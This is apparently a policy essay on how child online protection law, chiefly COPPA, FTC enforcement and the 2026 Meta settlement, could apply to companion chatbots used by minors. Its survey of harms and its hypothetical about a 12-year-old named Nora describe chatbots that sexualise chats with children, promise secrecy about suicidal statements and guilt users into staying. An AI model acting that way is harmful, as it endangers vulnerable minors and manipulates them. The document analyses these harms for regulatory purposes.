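# What child online protection law teaches about regulating companion chatbots

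## Companion chatbots, the minors who use them, and three kinds of protective law

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can sustain a social relationship over many conversations, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Replika and Character.AI are well-known apps built for companionship. On Character.AI, users create characters with their own personalities and talk to characters that other people have made public. Many users of companion chatbots are minors (people under 18). Lawmakers have begun to regulate these chatbots, mostly with legal tools first designed for websites, games and social media.

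Four features let users form a relationship with a text generator. First, the software stores details from earlier conversations, so a user who mentions an exam on Monday may get a question about it on Wednesday. Second, it has a persona, with a consistent name and manner of speaking. Third, its replies express affection, sympathy or hurt. Fourth, it prompts the user to return, through notifications or replies that make leaving awkward. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting an account, and companions that replied to such users with expressions of hurt and fear. The developers of XiaoIce, another companion with millions of users, explicitly tuned it for engagement.

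General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini share several of these features. Knox and colleagues therefore define a companion by its use, counting any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The definition affects which products a law would cover. When Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked young people which AI tool they used most often, 40% named ChatGPT, and the published list of answers includes no dedicated companion app. A statute limited to products marketed as companions would miss the software that minors mostly use, while one based on use would cover a tool that many of them open only for homework.

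### How many minors use them, and for what

Estimates of how many American teenagers use chatbots for companionship range from 12% to 72%, in large part because surveys ask different questions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 teenagers of the same ages and found that 72% had used an "AI companion" at least once, a term it defined to include ChatGPT or Claude used as a companion. The sample may also have contributed to the difference, since 341 of the 1,060 came from a panel that was not a random sample, according to EMARKETER's *Most Teens Have Tried AI Companions* (2025). The Common Sense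 survey also found that 33% used companions for social interaction and relationships. That figure is a better guide than 72% to how many teenagers have something like a relationship with a chatbot, though it is still more than twice either of Pew's figures for casual conversation and emotional support.

Many children use chatbots before their teens, although the most popular ones officially require users to be 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, reports use by 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigns for online safety. Six philanthropic donors, including the Bezos Family Foundation, funded the group's other 2026 survey, of 1,204 people in the same age range. In that survey, 40% of respondents who used AI had practised conversations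 or social skills with it, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems. The latter share rose from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 48% at 16 and 17. Only 5% would take a personal problem to a chatbot before anyone else, compared with 16% of those who rated their own happiness at six or lower out of ten.

Other surveys give higher or broader figures, but their samples fit the question less well. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a study of 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. Nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. The sample was not nationally representative, because the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Gault's *Massive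 New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. They were 15 to 22, so many were adults. The full title of Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital* page includes "Pinterest Report Launch", which suggests that the social media company had a role but does not show that it paid. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar share from a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, which also included young adults. Most of those who had a companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives.

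### Four groups of alleged harm

Critics of companion chatbots allege four main kinds of harm to minors: sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, emotional dependence, and the collection of intimate data.

The evidence on sexual content consists of case reports and a few surveys. Knox and colleagues cite press reports that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots "romantic or sensual" exchanges with children, and that xAI put a sexually explicit character into its Grok app while the app was rated for ages 12 and up. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, but the question did not separate sex from violence or anything else. Futurism reports that 19% of 1,000 American high school students surveyed by the Center for Democracy and Technology said they or a friend had used AI for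 a romantic relationship, so several students may have reported the same relationship. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses 253 Character.AI chats from 11 volunteers aged 13 to 21, a sample that cannot show how common any problem is. Parents and developmental psychologists who were shown excerpts pointed to grooming-like language and to characters leading the user into romance.

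The evidence on self-harm, the most serious allegation, again comes mainly from case reports. Yu and colleagues mention two adolescents who died by suicide after long conversations with AI companions. Families have sued Character.AI, and in August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. A chat log can show what the software told a teenager, but it is much harder to establish whether that caused the death. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI when distressed reported more suicidal thoughts and attempts, but Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data cannot show which came first. Anne Maheux, a psychologist outside the project, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest that the influence may run both ways. Researchers have also run experiments in which they simulate a teenager in crisis and grade the chatbot's replies,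 but these measure the product's behaviour and not its effect on real users.

Emotional dependence has the most survey data behind it, but nearly all of it is correlational. Common Sense Media found that 42% of daily AI users aged 9 to 17 would find it hard to go without AI for a month, compared with 20% of all users that age. But the survey counted search summaries and writing aids as AI, so some of this is dependence on homework help. Daily users were also lonelier, with 54% feeling lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than monthly or never. University of Ottawa researchers surveyed 39,761 Ontario students and found that the one in five who used chatbots for emotional support or personal advice were more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated. These correlations may arise because lonely children seek out chatbots. Knox and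 colleagues suggest that companion chatbots could also make matters worse because they lack the natural endings of human relationships, but they offer this as a hypothesis for later trials.

Surveys show that minors disclose a great deal of intimate data to AI, and critics infer that this harms them. In Common Sense Media's sample, 57% of young AI users had asked about their health or body. Most young people (71%) knew that companies might train AI on what they typed. James Steyer, the group's founder, complained in its *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* that teenagers were sharing such details with companies that do not have their interests at heart. None of these figures measures harm from the disclosure.

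### What young users say they gain

Many young users say the chatbots help. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) covers a national study, which AJMC (2026) lists as a *JAMA Pediatrics* paper by McBain and colleagues. The study found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a survey a year earlier. Of those who had sought such advice, 92% called it somewhat or very helpful, and 63% had told nobody, so the company may hold the only record of the problem.

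Privacy is part of the appeal. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a study by the research firm Surgo Health in which young people valued anonymity and instant support without judgement. Some had no alternative at the time. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether his grades would be fine. The parents and psychologists whom Yu and colleagues interviewed were wary, but they saw some value in rehearsing real relationships with a character, as long as the conversation suited the user's age.

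A user's rating of a reply is weak evidence of lasting benefit. Surgo Health found that short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time, and that neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced other care. In Common Sense Media's survey, 39% of the young people who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. A law that bars minors from chatbots would also end those referrals.

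### Consent, age checks and design duties

Consent laws require a company to ask a parent's permission before it collects a child's personal data. The main American example is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which defines a "child" as a person under 13; some foreign laws use the word for everyone under 18. COPPA's main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Many enforcement cases against companies end in a consent decree, also called a consent judgment, which is a settlement entered as a court order so that the court can punish a company for breaking it. The "consent" in these terms does not refer to parental consent. Under COPPA, a service for a general audience owes duties to a child only once it has actual knowledge, meaning that it knows the user is a child, so a company can avoid those duties by not asking users'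 ages.

Age-check laws require a company to establish a user's age before giving access to all or part of a service. Any method of doing this is called age assurance. The weakest is self-declaration, in which the company asks for a birth date and accepts the answer. Age verification relies on a document, an official record or a credential based on one. Age estimation uses a physical trait, usually captured in a photograph of the face, while age prediction uses account activity, such as what the user writes about and when. A phone's operating system or app store can also send an app an age signal, which gives only an age band, so the app doesn't have to collect proof itself. Every method produces errors. Here, a false positive is a minor wrongly classed as an adult, and a false negative is an adult wrongly classed as a minor, though some evaluations reverse the terms.

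A design code sets legal duties for how a company builds a service for minors, such as assessing risks and making default settings protective. For a chatbot, these duties might forbid sexual replies to minors, require a referral to a crisis line when a user mentions suicide, or ban messages that plead with the user to stay. The research behind such safeguards is thin. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI and found that, for most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. They had built few and evaluated fewer, often measuring technical performance instead of protection from harm.

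### One conversation under each kind of law

Suppose Nora, who is 12, opens an account on a companion app by entering a birth year that makes her 19. Every night for six weeks, she talks to a character written as an older boy. One evening she tells it the name of her school and the medicine she takes for panic attacks. The character flirts with her, then turns the conversation sexual. Later she writes that she would rather not wake up tomorrow, and it replies that it understands and that this can stay between them. When she says goodnight, it tells her how lonely it gets when she leaves.

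A consent law could cover the collection of information about Nora's school and medicine. If the company knew her age, it would need a parent's permission before collecting either, and her parents would at least learn that the account existed. But because of the false birth year, the company may not have actual knowledge of her age. Even if a parent agreed, that alone would not change the flirting, the secrecy or the plea at bedtime. COPPA would not protect a 14-year-old in the same conversation.

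A working age check could prevent all four harms by letting the company refuse her an account. She would then lose whatever comfort the six weeks gave her, and she might find another app that does not check. If the company instead admits her to a version for minors, her safety depends on how that version behaves. If the check mistakes her for an adult, she is back where she was. The check may also collect a face scan or an identity document from her and from every adult user, adding to the sensitive data already stored.

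Design duties regulate the chatbot's replies. They could rule out the undressing scene, require a crisis referral in place of the promise of secrecy, and forbid the lonely goodnight message. If they protect only minors, though, the company still has to find out that Nora is one. A duty that covers only replies also leaves the information about her school and her medicine on the company's servers. Dependence is the hardest of the four problems to address, since most of the messages over the six weeks may have been ones that nobody would object to. In interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents tended to judge a chat by a single alarming message, while psychologists looked for patterns over time. A filter that checks one reply at a time can miss those patterns.

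### How a chatbot differs from a social network

On a social network, other users write the harmful posts, and the company stores, ranks and displays them. In a companion chat, the company's own software generates the harmful words, in private and anew each time. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but a company whose model wrote the words has a weaker claim to that protection.

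Enforcement is harder for companion chatbots because chats are private and each reply is newly generated. Other people can see and report a public post, but usually only the minor sees a companion's replies. Of the young people who told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had shown or said something wrong for their age, 33% had told a trusted adult and 53% had not. Social network moderators can delete a post and use software to find copies of it, but deleting one chatbot reply does not prevent a similar one with different wording. A regulator who wants to know what a companion tells minors has to test it many times and estimate how often it goes wrong, and that rate can change whenever the company updates the model.

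## The US children's privacy law and its enforcement record since 2000

Congress passed COPPA in 1998, after the FTC examined 212 websites for children and found that 89% of them collected personal information, often without a parent's knowledge. Some asked about the parents' income. Bedoya (2023), then an FTC commissioner, reviewed the record of the law's passage in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* and found that its supporters worried about relationships as well as data. Senator Richard Bryan, who wrote the bill, warned parents that marketers could talk to their children online, "developing a relationship without your knowledge". Kathryn Montgomery, who ran a group concerned with children's media, told senators about a Batman website that urged children to fill in a "census" as good citizens of Gotham. She said the character was meant to "develop a personal relationship with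 the child" and then ask for personal details. Much of that description would fit a companion chatbot today, but COPPA regulates only the collection of the details, not the relationship.

### How COPPA works

COPPA applies to a commercial website, app or other online service if it is "directed to children" under 13, or if it is for a general audience but the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC judges whether a service is directed to children from its subject matter, artwork, use of cartoon characters, advertising and any evidence about who uses it. The operator of such a service must treat every user as a child, unless children are only a secondary audience, in which case it may ask users' ages and apply the rules to those who say they are under 13. Personal information includes names, addresses, precise location, photographs,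 voice recordings and the identifying codes that let advertisers recognise a device over time.

An operator covered by the law must publish a privacy policy and send the parent a notice of what it wants to collect and why. It needs "verifiable parental consent" before it collects the child's data, apart from the little it needs to contact the parent. According to the FTC, the consent method must be "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology" to ensure that the person agreeing is the parent. Operators may use a card payment, a signed form, a call to trained staff or a check of the parent's identity document, among other methods. Afterwards the parent can inspect the data, have it deleted and forbid further collection. The operator must also secure the data, keep it no longer than reasonably necessary, and not demand more of it than an activity requires.

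Parents cannot sue under COPPA. The FTC investigates and, when it wants a civil penalty, usually refers the case to the Department of Justice, which files it in federal court. State attorneys general can also sue, as a group of states did against Meta. The maximum penalty in September 2025 was $53,088 per violation per day, according to Reed Smith's *It's all about the kids*. For a service with millions of young users, the theoretical total is so large that the amount a company pays depends on what it negotiates.

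### Why companies prefer not to know

Because the actual-knowledge standard favors services that don't know their users' ages, a general-audience service has little reason to check ages carefully. Most large services ask for a birth date, turn away anyone who enters an age under 13, and state in their terms that younger children may not join. This is inexpensive and gives the company a record of having asked. A child can get past the check by entering an earlier birth year. Because the service then officially has no child users, it never has to ask a parent for consent.

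Parents often help their children get around age limits. For *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011), danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Facebook barred under-13s, yet 55% of the parents of 12-year-olds said their child had an account. Of those parents, 82% had known about it when the child signed up, and 76% had helped create it. In a sense these parents had consented, but they received none of the rights that COPPA attaches to consent, and Facebook had a false age on file. The survey relied on what parents reported about one website, and it cannot show that they would have completed a formal consent process had Facebook offered one. It does show that an official ban can fail even when parents are paying attention. Younger children also use the most popular chatbots despite the same official minimum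 age.

A false birth date does not always protect the company, because investigators can find other evidence that it knew a user was under 13. The FTC alleged that YouTube had promoted itself to toy makers as a leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11, while telling an advertising firm that it had no users under 13. Kurbo, a weight-loss app for young people, let hundreds of users keep their accounts after they changed their birth dates to show that they were under 13, according to the FTC. *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks* (Brandenburg and Vandris, 2026) advises companies to evaluate whether they already know they have users under 13. But the evidence in these cases was in sales pitches and account records, and finding it required an investigation.

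### The enforcement record in numbers

The FTC had brought 28 COPPA cases by October 2018, with a little over $10 million in penalties, or roughly $360,000 a case. The *Federal Trade Commission Report to Congress on COPPA Staffing, Enforcement and Remedies* covers the five years to May 2022 in more detail. In that time the agency had 80 formal investigations open and announced 11 cases, all of which settled. Many of the 80 investigations were still active at the end, so 11 out of 80 is not a success rate. The equivalent of 9 to 11 full-time staff worked on COPPA each year, including those who revised the rule, ran workshops and answered a hotline.

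The FTC had brought at least 46 cases by the end of 2025. These were the 28 in its own count, eight more by May 2022 that alleged violations of the COPPA Rule, and at least ten since then, against Epic Games, the classroom service Edmodo, Amazon, Microsoft, the messaging apps NGL and Sendit, the publisher of the game *Genshin Impact*, TikTok, Disney and the toy maker Apitor. That is fewer than two cases a year since the rule took effect in 2000. The pace has been uneven. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the FTC announced no privacy settlements between January and September 2025, and then three in a single week, all involving children. The agency had lost several of its leaders by then. It was operating with two commissioners instead of the full five by the end of the year, according to Mondaq's *Privacy law recap 2025*.

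Penalties have grown, though the announced figure can be far more than the company pays. The FTC's report to Congress lists four cases in which the agency agreed to suspend most or much of the penalty:

| Company | Year | Penalty set | Amount due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore Talent, a casting website | 2018 | $500,000 | $235,000 |
| HyperBeard, a maker of children's games | 2020 | $4 million | $150,000 |
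| Recolor, a colouring app | 2021 | $3 million | $100,000 |
| OpenX, an advertising exchange | 2021 | $7.5 million | $2 million |

Together these companies had to pay about a sixth of their penalties. In the HyperBeard and Recolor cases the FTC cited inability to pay, and HyperBeard would owe the full sum if it was found to have misrepresented its finances. A rival has less reason to change its own app if HyperBeard pays $150,000 than if it pays $4 million, though bankrupting a small developer may serve nobody. Berg's *COPPA as Catalyst* proposes a stricter and more transparent scheme, borrowed from the US Environmental Protection Agency, that bases penalties on what a company gained and how serious the violation was.

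Commissioners have also disagreed about whether the violations deserve large penalties. Noah Phillips, then a commissioner, dissented in the HyperBeard case and wrote that many violations of privacy statutes, including COPPA, involve little harm in the traditional sense. Bedoya's statement replies to that view by pointing to adults who used Musical.ly to send children sexual messages, and to a hacker who broke into the network where the toy maker VTech stored children's photographs and home addresses. These examples make a stronger case for large penalties where a design let strangers reach children than in the HyperBeard case, where the company allegedly let advertisers track children who were playing games.

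### From deleting data to changing products

The largest settlements required companies to change their practices as well as pay. In 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, of which $136 million went to the FTC and the rest to New York State. They also had to build a system for channel owners to mark videos made for children. YouTube treats those videos differently, for instance by not showing viewers personalised advertising, so it did not have to find out each viewer's age. The system depends on owners labelling their videos honestly, and in September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million over allegations that it had mislabelled videos. Disney's settlement also requires it to run a special review of its labels, which it can stop if YouTube starts establishing the age band of all its users. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Enforcement Lessons From Disney and Four Other FTC Children's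 Privacy Actions* calls this a novel incentive for age verification.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in December 2022 to a $275 million penalty under COPPA. The FTC alleged that the game's default settings put children and teenagers into live voice contact with strangers, and that Epic had made the setting to turn it off hard to find. Epic had to turn off voice and text chat by default for both groups. COPPA does not cover teenagers, so the FTC based this requirement on the FTC Act, the general consumer protection statute, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices towards customers of any age.

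Two cases involved machine learning. In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million after the FTC alleged that the company had kept the recordings of tens of thousands of children who spoke to Alexa, its voice assistant, with no plan to delete them. A 2022 settlement went further by requiring Kurbo and its owner, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), to destroy any models or algorithms they had developed with data collected illegally from children. They also paid $1.5 million and deleted the data itself, and they had to delete any child's data within a year of the child's last use of the app.

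Destroying a model takes away what the company gained from the data, which deleting the data alone does not do. If a companion app had fine-tuned its own small model on children's chats, this remedy would be practical and would probably frighten the company more than a penalty. General-purpose models are harder cases because they are expensive to train and draw on many sources, and a developer cannot cleanly remove one group's conversations afterwards. A court would have to decide whether some illegally collected chats justified destroying a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The Kurbo settlement offers little guidance on that question because it concerned a single weight-loss service.

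### TikTok: two lawsuits and a disputed release

The case against TikTok lasted longer than any of these. It began with Musical.ly, an app for short videos set to music, which the Chinese company ByteDance bought in December 2017 and merged into TikTok in August 2018. Until October 2016, the app had a tab that listed other users within 50 miles, whom anyone could follow or message. It did not ask new users their age until July 2017. The government's complaint of February 2019 alleged that the company knew many of its users were under 13 and had received thousands of complaints from parents whose children had opened accounts without their knowledge (PPC Land, 2026).

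Musical.ly settled at once for $5.7 million, almost twice the previous record for a COPPA penalty, and a court entered the settlement as an order on 27 March 2019. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million* describes each section of the proposed order. The company had to obey COPPA permanently. For ten years it also had to report changes in its corporate structure and create records of its compliance, of complaints about its handling of data, and of each screen through which it collected information from children. The government could demand documents and sworn testimony with 14 days' notice. COPPA already applied to the company, but the order meant that a violation would also be contempt of court, which the government could pursue without starting a new case.

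In August 2024 the government sued TikTok and ByteDance over much the same conduct. It alleged that, while the 2019 order was in force, TikTok had knowingly let children open ordinary accounts, collected their data without parental consent and frequently failed to delete it when parents asked. Human reviewers allegedly spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child. TikTok had also let people sign up through Google or Facebook without passing its own birth-date screen. The order had not guaranteed good behaviour, but the FTC has said that its new investigation grew out of a review of TikTok's compliance with that order, so without the monitoring the second case might never have been brought.

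The parties settled on 21 August 2026, before any court had ruled on the allegations. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026), the settlement required $300 million immediately and another $100 million once a court ended the 2019 order. The department asked the court to end the order the same day, with TikTok's consent. Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, writes that release from supervision was apparently worth $100 million to the company. ComplexDiscovery reads the deal similarly but cautions that this is an interpretation, since the parties never said what each payment was for. The motion to the court did not mention the amount.

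The government's main argument was that circumstances had changed. Since January 2026 a joint venture under American control had run TikTok in the United States, with ByteDance keeping 19.9%. The government called this new company a successor to Musical.ly "thrice removed" and said that the order imposed duties on it that Congress had never required. The government also relied on a TikTok employee's sworn statement that every user now had to enter a birth date, that AI scanned profiles, captions and direct messages for signs of a child, and that human reviewers looked at the flagged accounts. TikTok said it removed tens of thousands of suspected under-13 accounts this way. PPC Land points out that the statement gave no figures for how many of those removals were correct or how many children remained.

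Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, objected that the deal imposed no new obligations on TikTok and removed the existing ones. It also called the $400 million a drop in the bucket compared with annual revenue, which it put at $33 billion. At that rate, the payment is less than five days' revenue. The objection about obligations seems stronger, given the changes Epic had to make alongside a smaller penalty.

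On 18 September Judge George Wu issued a tentative ruling, a preliminary view that judges in his district circulate before a hearing. He would deny "without prejudice" the Justice Department's motion to end the TikTok order, which leaves the government free to try again with more evidence (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection*). The government had claimed that the settlement was a lasting remedy that made the order unnecessary. Wu wrote that without further details the court "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). At the hearing on 21 September he said he would not end the order just because the department asked him to, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

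The motion before the judge concerned only the 2019 order, so MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) seems too broad in describing the ruling as a rejection of the whole $400 million settlement. Because the judge refused the motion, the condition for the second payment, of $100 million, was not met, but the $300 million did not depend on it. TikTok's reporting and record-keeping duties also continue into 2029 as a result, and the ban on violating COPPA has no end date. TikTok can still face private claims too. Law360's *TikTok Loses Bid To Trim Kids' Data Privacy Suit In Calif* reports that, days after the hearing, a federal judge in California refused to narrow a proposed class action on behalf of users under 13 and left for later whether TikTok's earlier settlements block it.

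### What researchers have measured

Few studies have tried to measure whether COPPA changes what companies do. In the largest audit, *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Irwin Reyes and colleagues (2018) ran 5,855 popular free Android apps for children on phones modified to record how each app handled personal data. A program tapped the screen at random in place of a child. Random tapping cannot provide a parent's verified consent, so any personal data the apps sent was sent without it. The researchers concluded that a majority of the apps were potentially breaking COPPA, mostly because of advertising and analytics code from other companies. In 19% of the apps, that code had terms that forbade its use in products for children.

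The word "potentially" is necessary because the researchers could see the data leave but not always what the recipient did with it, and COPPA permits some uses without consent. Even so, 18 years after the rule took effect and after 28 enforcement cases, apparent violations were common among apps made specifically for children. COPPA is strongest for these services because their operators cannot claim not to know their users' ages.

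The YouTube settlement had a clearer effect. *COPPAcalypse?* (Garrett Johnson and colleagues, 2023) followed 5,066 leading American channels before and after January 2020, when YouTube stopped personalised advertising on children's videos and switched off features such as comments. Compared with other channels, those that made videos for children cut their output by 13% and moved towards content for other audiences. Views of children's channels fell by 22%. Comparing them with other channels is a reasonable way to isolate the settlement's effect, although the pandemic began two months later and may have affected children's viewing differently. The study could not determine whether the missing videos were worth watching, and so whether children were worse off without them. But it did find that a rule about data can reduce what companies make for children, and a chatbot developer that faces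 the same costs may prefer to declare its product unsuitable for children.

### Applying the law to a chatbot

COPPA applies most simply to products directed to young children, such as talking toys and story-telling apps, because the company needs a parent's consent from the start. The FTC's September 2025 case against Apitor involved toy robots that children controlled through an app, but it concerned location data rather than conversation. The agency alleged that the app let a third party in China collect children's locations. It agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which it suspended because Apitor could not pay.

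The law covers a general assistant or companion app with a minimum age of 13 only if the company has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Nora, the 12-year-old with the false birth year, might tell her companion that she is in seventh grade. FTC guidance for ordinary websites suggests that a company may lack actual knowledge if a child gives her age in a post that no employee has noticed. On a chatbot, the company's own software receives the statement, adapts its replies to it and may store it for later conversations. It would be odd for a company to use Nora's age to personalise a chat while denying that it knew her age. The company could answer that no employee had read the message, and that people often invent ages when they role-play with characters. The courts do not appear to have settled the point. It is also unclear whether age prediction gives a company actual knowledge, because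 it produces only a probability that a user is a child.

The FTC amended the COPPA Rule in 2025, for the first time since 2013, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. The new version treats biometric data, such as a voiceprint or facial template, as personal information, according to JD Supra's *Overview of FTC's 2026 Children's Privacy Focus*. Companies must have a written policy on how long they keep children's data, and they cannot keep it indefinitely. They must also obtain separate parental consent before passing a child's data to others for purposes not integral to the service, and the FTC said training AI was such a purpose. This consent requirement restricts the sale of children's chats to an AI developer more clearly than it restricts a developer's use of its own users' chats, although that developer still needs a parent's consent to collect them.

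The FTC's final rule left out a proposal that would have mattered a good deal for companion chatbots. The 2023 draft would have stopped companies from using exceptions to the consent requirement to prompt children to stay online longer. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya named that ban among the changes he was proudest of.

An age check can itself violate COPPA if it collects a face scan or an identity document from a child without a parent's consent, as Mondaq's *FTC announces COPPA policy enforcement statement* explains. On 25 February 2026 the FTC promised not to bring COPPA cases over data that general-audience and mixed-audience services collect solely to determine age. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists the main conditions: the company must use the data for nothing else, protect it with reasonable security and delete it once the check is complete.

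The promise removes a legal risk for companies that check ages without creating one for companies that don't. A company that runs a good check and finds a 12-year-old then has actual knowledge and must get a parent's consent or close the account. A competitor that relies on typed birth dates can keep her as a customer. The statement also covers only the FTC's decisions about which cases to bring, and states can enforce COPPA too.

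### The inquiry into seven chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, approve characters, profit from engagement and use what people say in conversation. The agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry or part of a company's business (Alston & Bird, 2025). The orders are not accusations, but the answers can lead to a lawsuit. Such studies are slow; an earlier one, on social media and video streaming companies, began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024.

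The chatbot inquiry does not appear to have produced a public report or a lawsuit by early December 2026, and no COPPA case against a companion chatbot maker seems to have become public. Cybersecurity Law Report lists chatbot companions among five FTC actions on children's privacy from late 2025, but this probably refers to the inquiry. In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, but according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, they concerned a different subject, the risks of the most advanced AI models.

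### Teenagers, and what the chatbot says

COPPA gives no rights to the teenagers aged 13 to 17 whose families have brought the best-known lawsuits, and it does not limit what a companion can say to users of any age. The FTC Act addresses some of these gaps. Loeb & Loeb report that FTC officials now ask whether a service's design harms children, what causes the harm, and whether the agency has the power to address the cause. A company that advertised its companion as safe for teenagers while knowing otherwise could face a charge of deception. The Epic settlement suggests that a harmful default setting can count as unfair, even for users over 12. But the agency would have to prove unfairness or deception case by case. Applying the FTC Act to a chatbot's replies would also be new for the agency, because Epic's settings exposed users to dangerous strangers, whereas a companion's dangerous words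 come from the product itself.

Congress has considered broader laws but has not enacted one. COPPA 2.0 would extend similar privacy protection to everyone under 17, which would mainly give a 15-year-old more control over what a chatbot company did with her messages. The bill passed the Senate unanimously on 5 March 2026 but had stalled in the House of Representatives by the summer. By then, several bills specific to chatbots had also stalled in committee.

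## The 2026 court settlement between Meta and the states

State attorneys general got around COPPA's main limits when they sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in 2023. They brought a COPPA claim about the data of children under 13, but they also sued under state consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair and deceptive business practices. Those laws protect teenagers as well as children, and the states used them to challenge how Meta designed its apps and what it told the public about them. The case ended on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial. Under the resulting consent judgment, Meta must limit how long and how late minors can use the apps. It must also pay about $12 billion over ten years, or more if its rivals accept similar rules.

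### Claims about design and deception

The states chose these claims partly because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Fortune, 2026) explains that the states instead sued over Meta's own product design, business practices and statements. California's lawyer told the jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm.

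Section 230 still blocked part of the states' case. In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court for Northern California narrowed the unfair design claim to three kinds of feature: filters that alter a person's appearance, features for restricting time on the apps, and Instagram's option to run several accounts. This excluded infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user swipes. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, pointed out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the settlement does not address infinite scroll either.

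For the deception claim, the states compared more than a hundred of Meta's public statements with its internal documents. In one statement, Meta told the BBC in 2018 that a wish to make its apps addictive played no part in their design. But one employee had written internally that Instagram was a drug, and 56% of the teenage users surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media, according to an internal presentation from 2023. Meta argued that its denials could not be false because the main psychiatric manuals list no disorder called social media addiction. The judge disagreed, reasoning that an ordinary listener could take the denials to mean that Meta had not designed its apps to cause compulsive use, and that a jury could find that untrue.

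### The ruling of June 2026

Before the trial, each side asked the judge to decide parts of the case in its favour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 29 June, gave the states one clear win under COPPA. The judge found that Meta had not notified parents, obtained their consent or given them a way to review their children's data. Meta had formally denied this, but only on the ground that it could not ask the parents of children "whom Meta does not know exist". The judge left for trial whether COPPA required Meta to do any of these things.

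That depended on whether the apps were partly directed to children or, if not, whether Meta had actual knowledge of users under 13. On the first point, the states produced an internal document with a count of about 5 million monthly U.S. visitors under 13 to Facebook's website. Meta cited its minimum age and statistics showing that most of its users were adults.

The dispute about actual knowledge centred on accounts that Meta had blocked. When a user changes a birth date to one that makes them under 13, or a human reviewer thinks the photographs show a child, Meta blocks the account and allows 30 days for proof of age. The states argued that by then Meta knew the user was under 13. Meta replied that it only suspected this, and that it told reviewers to block an account when in doubt. It also cited an employee's finding that 70% of the accounts with such birth date changes seemed to be involved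 in fraud, with the owners trying to get the accounts deleted. The judge observed that Meta did not claim that every such account was fraudulent.

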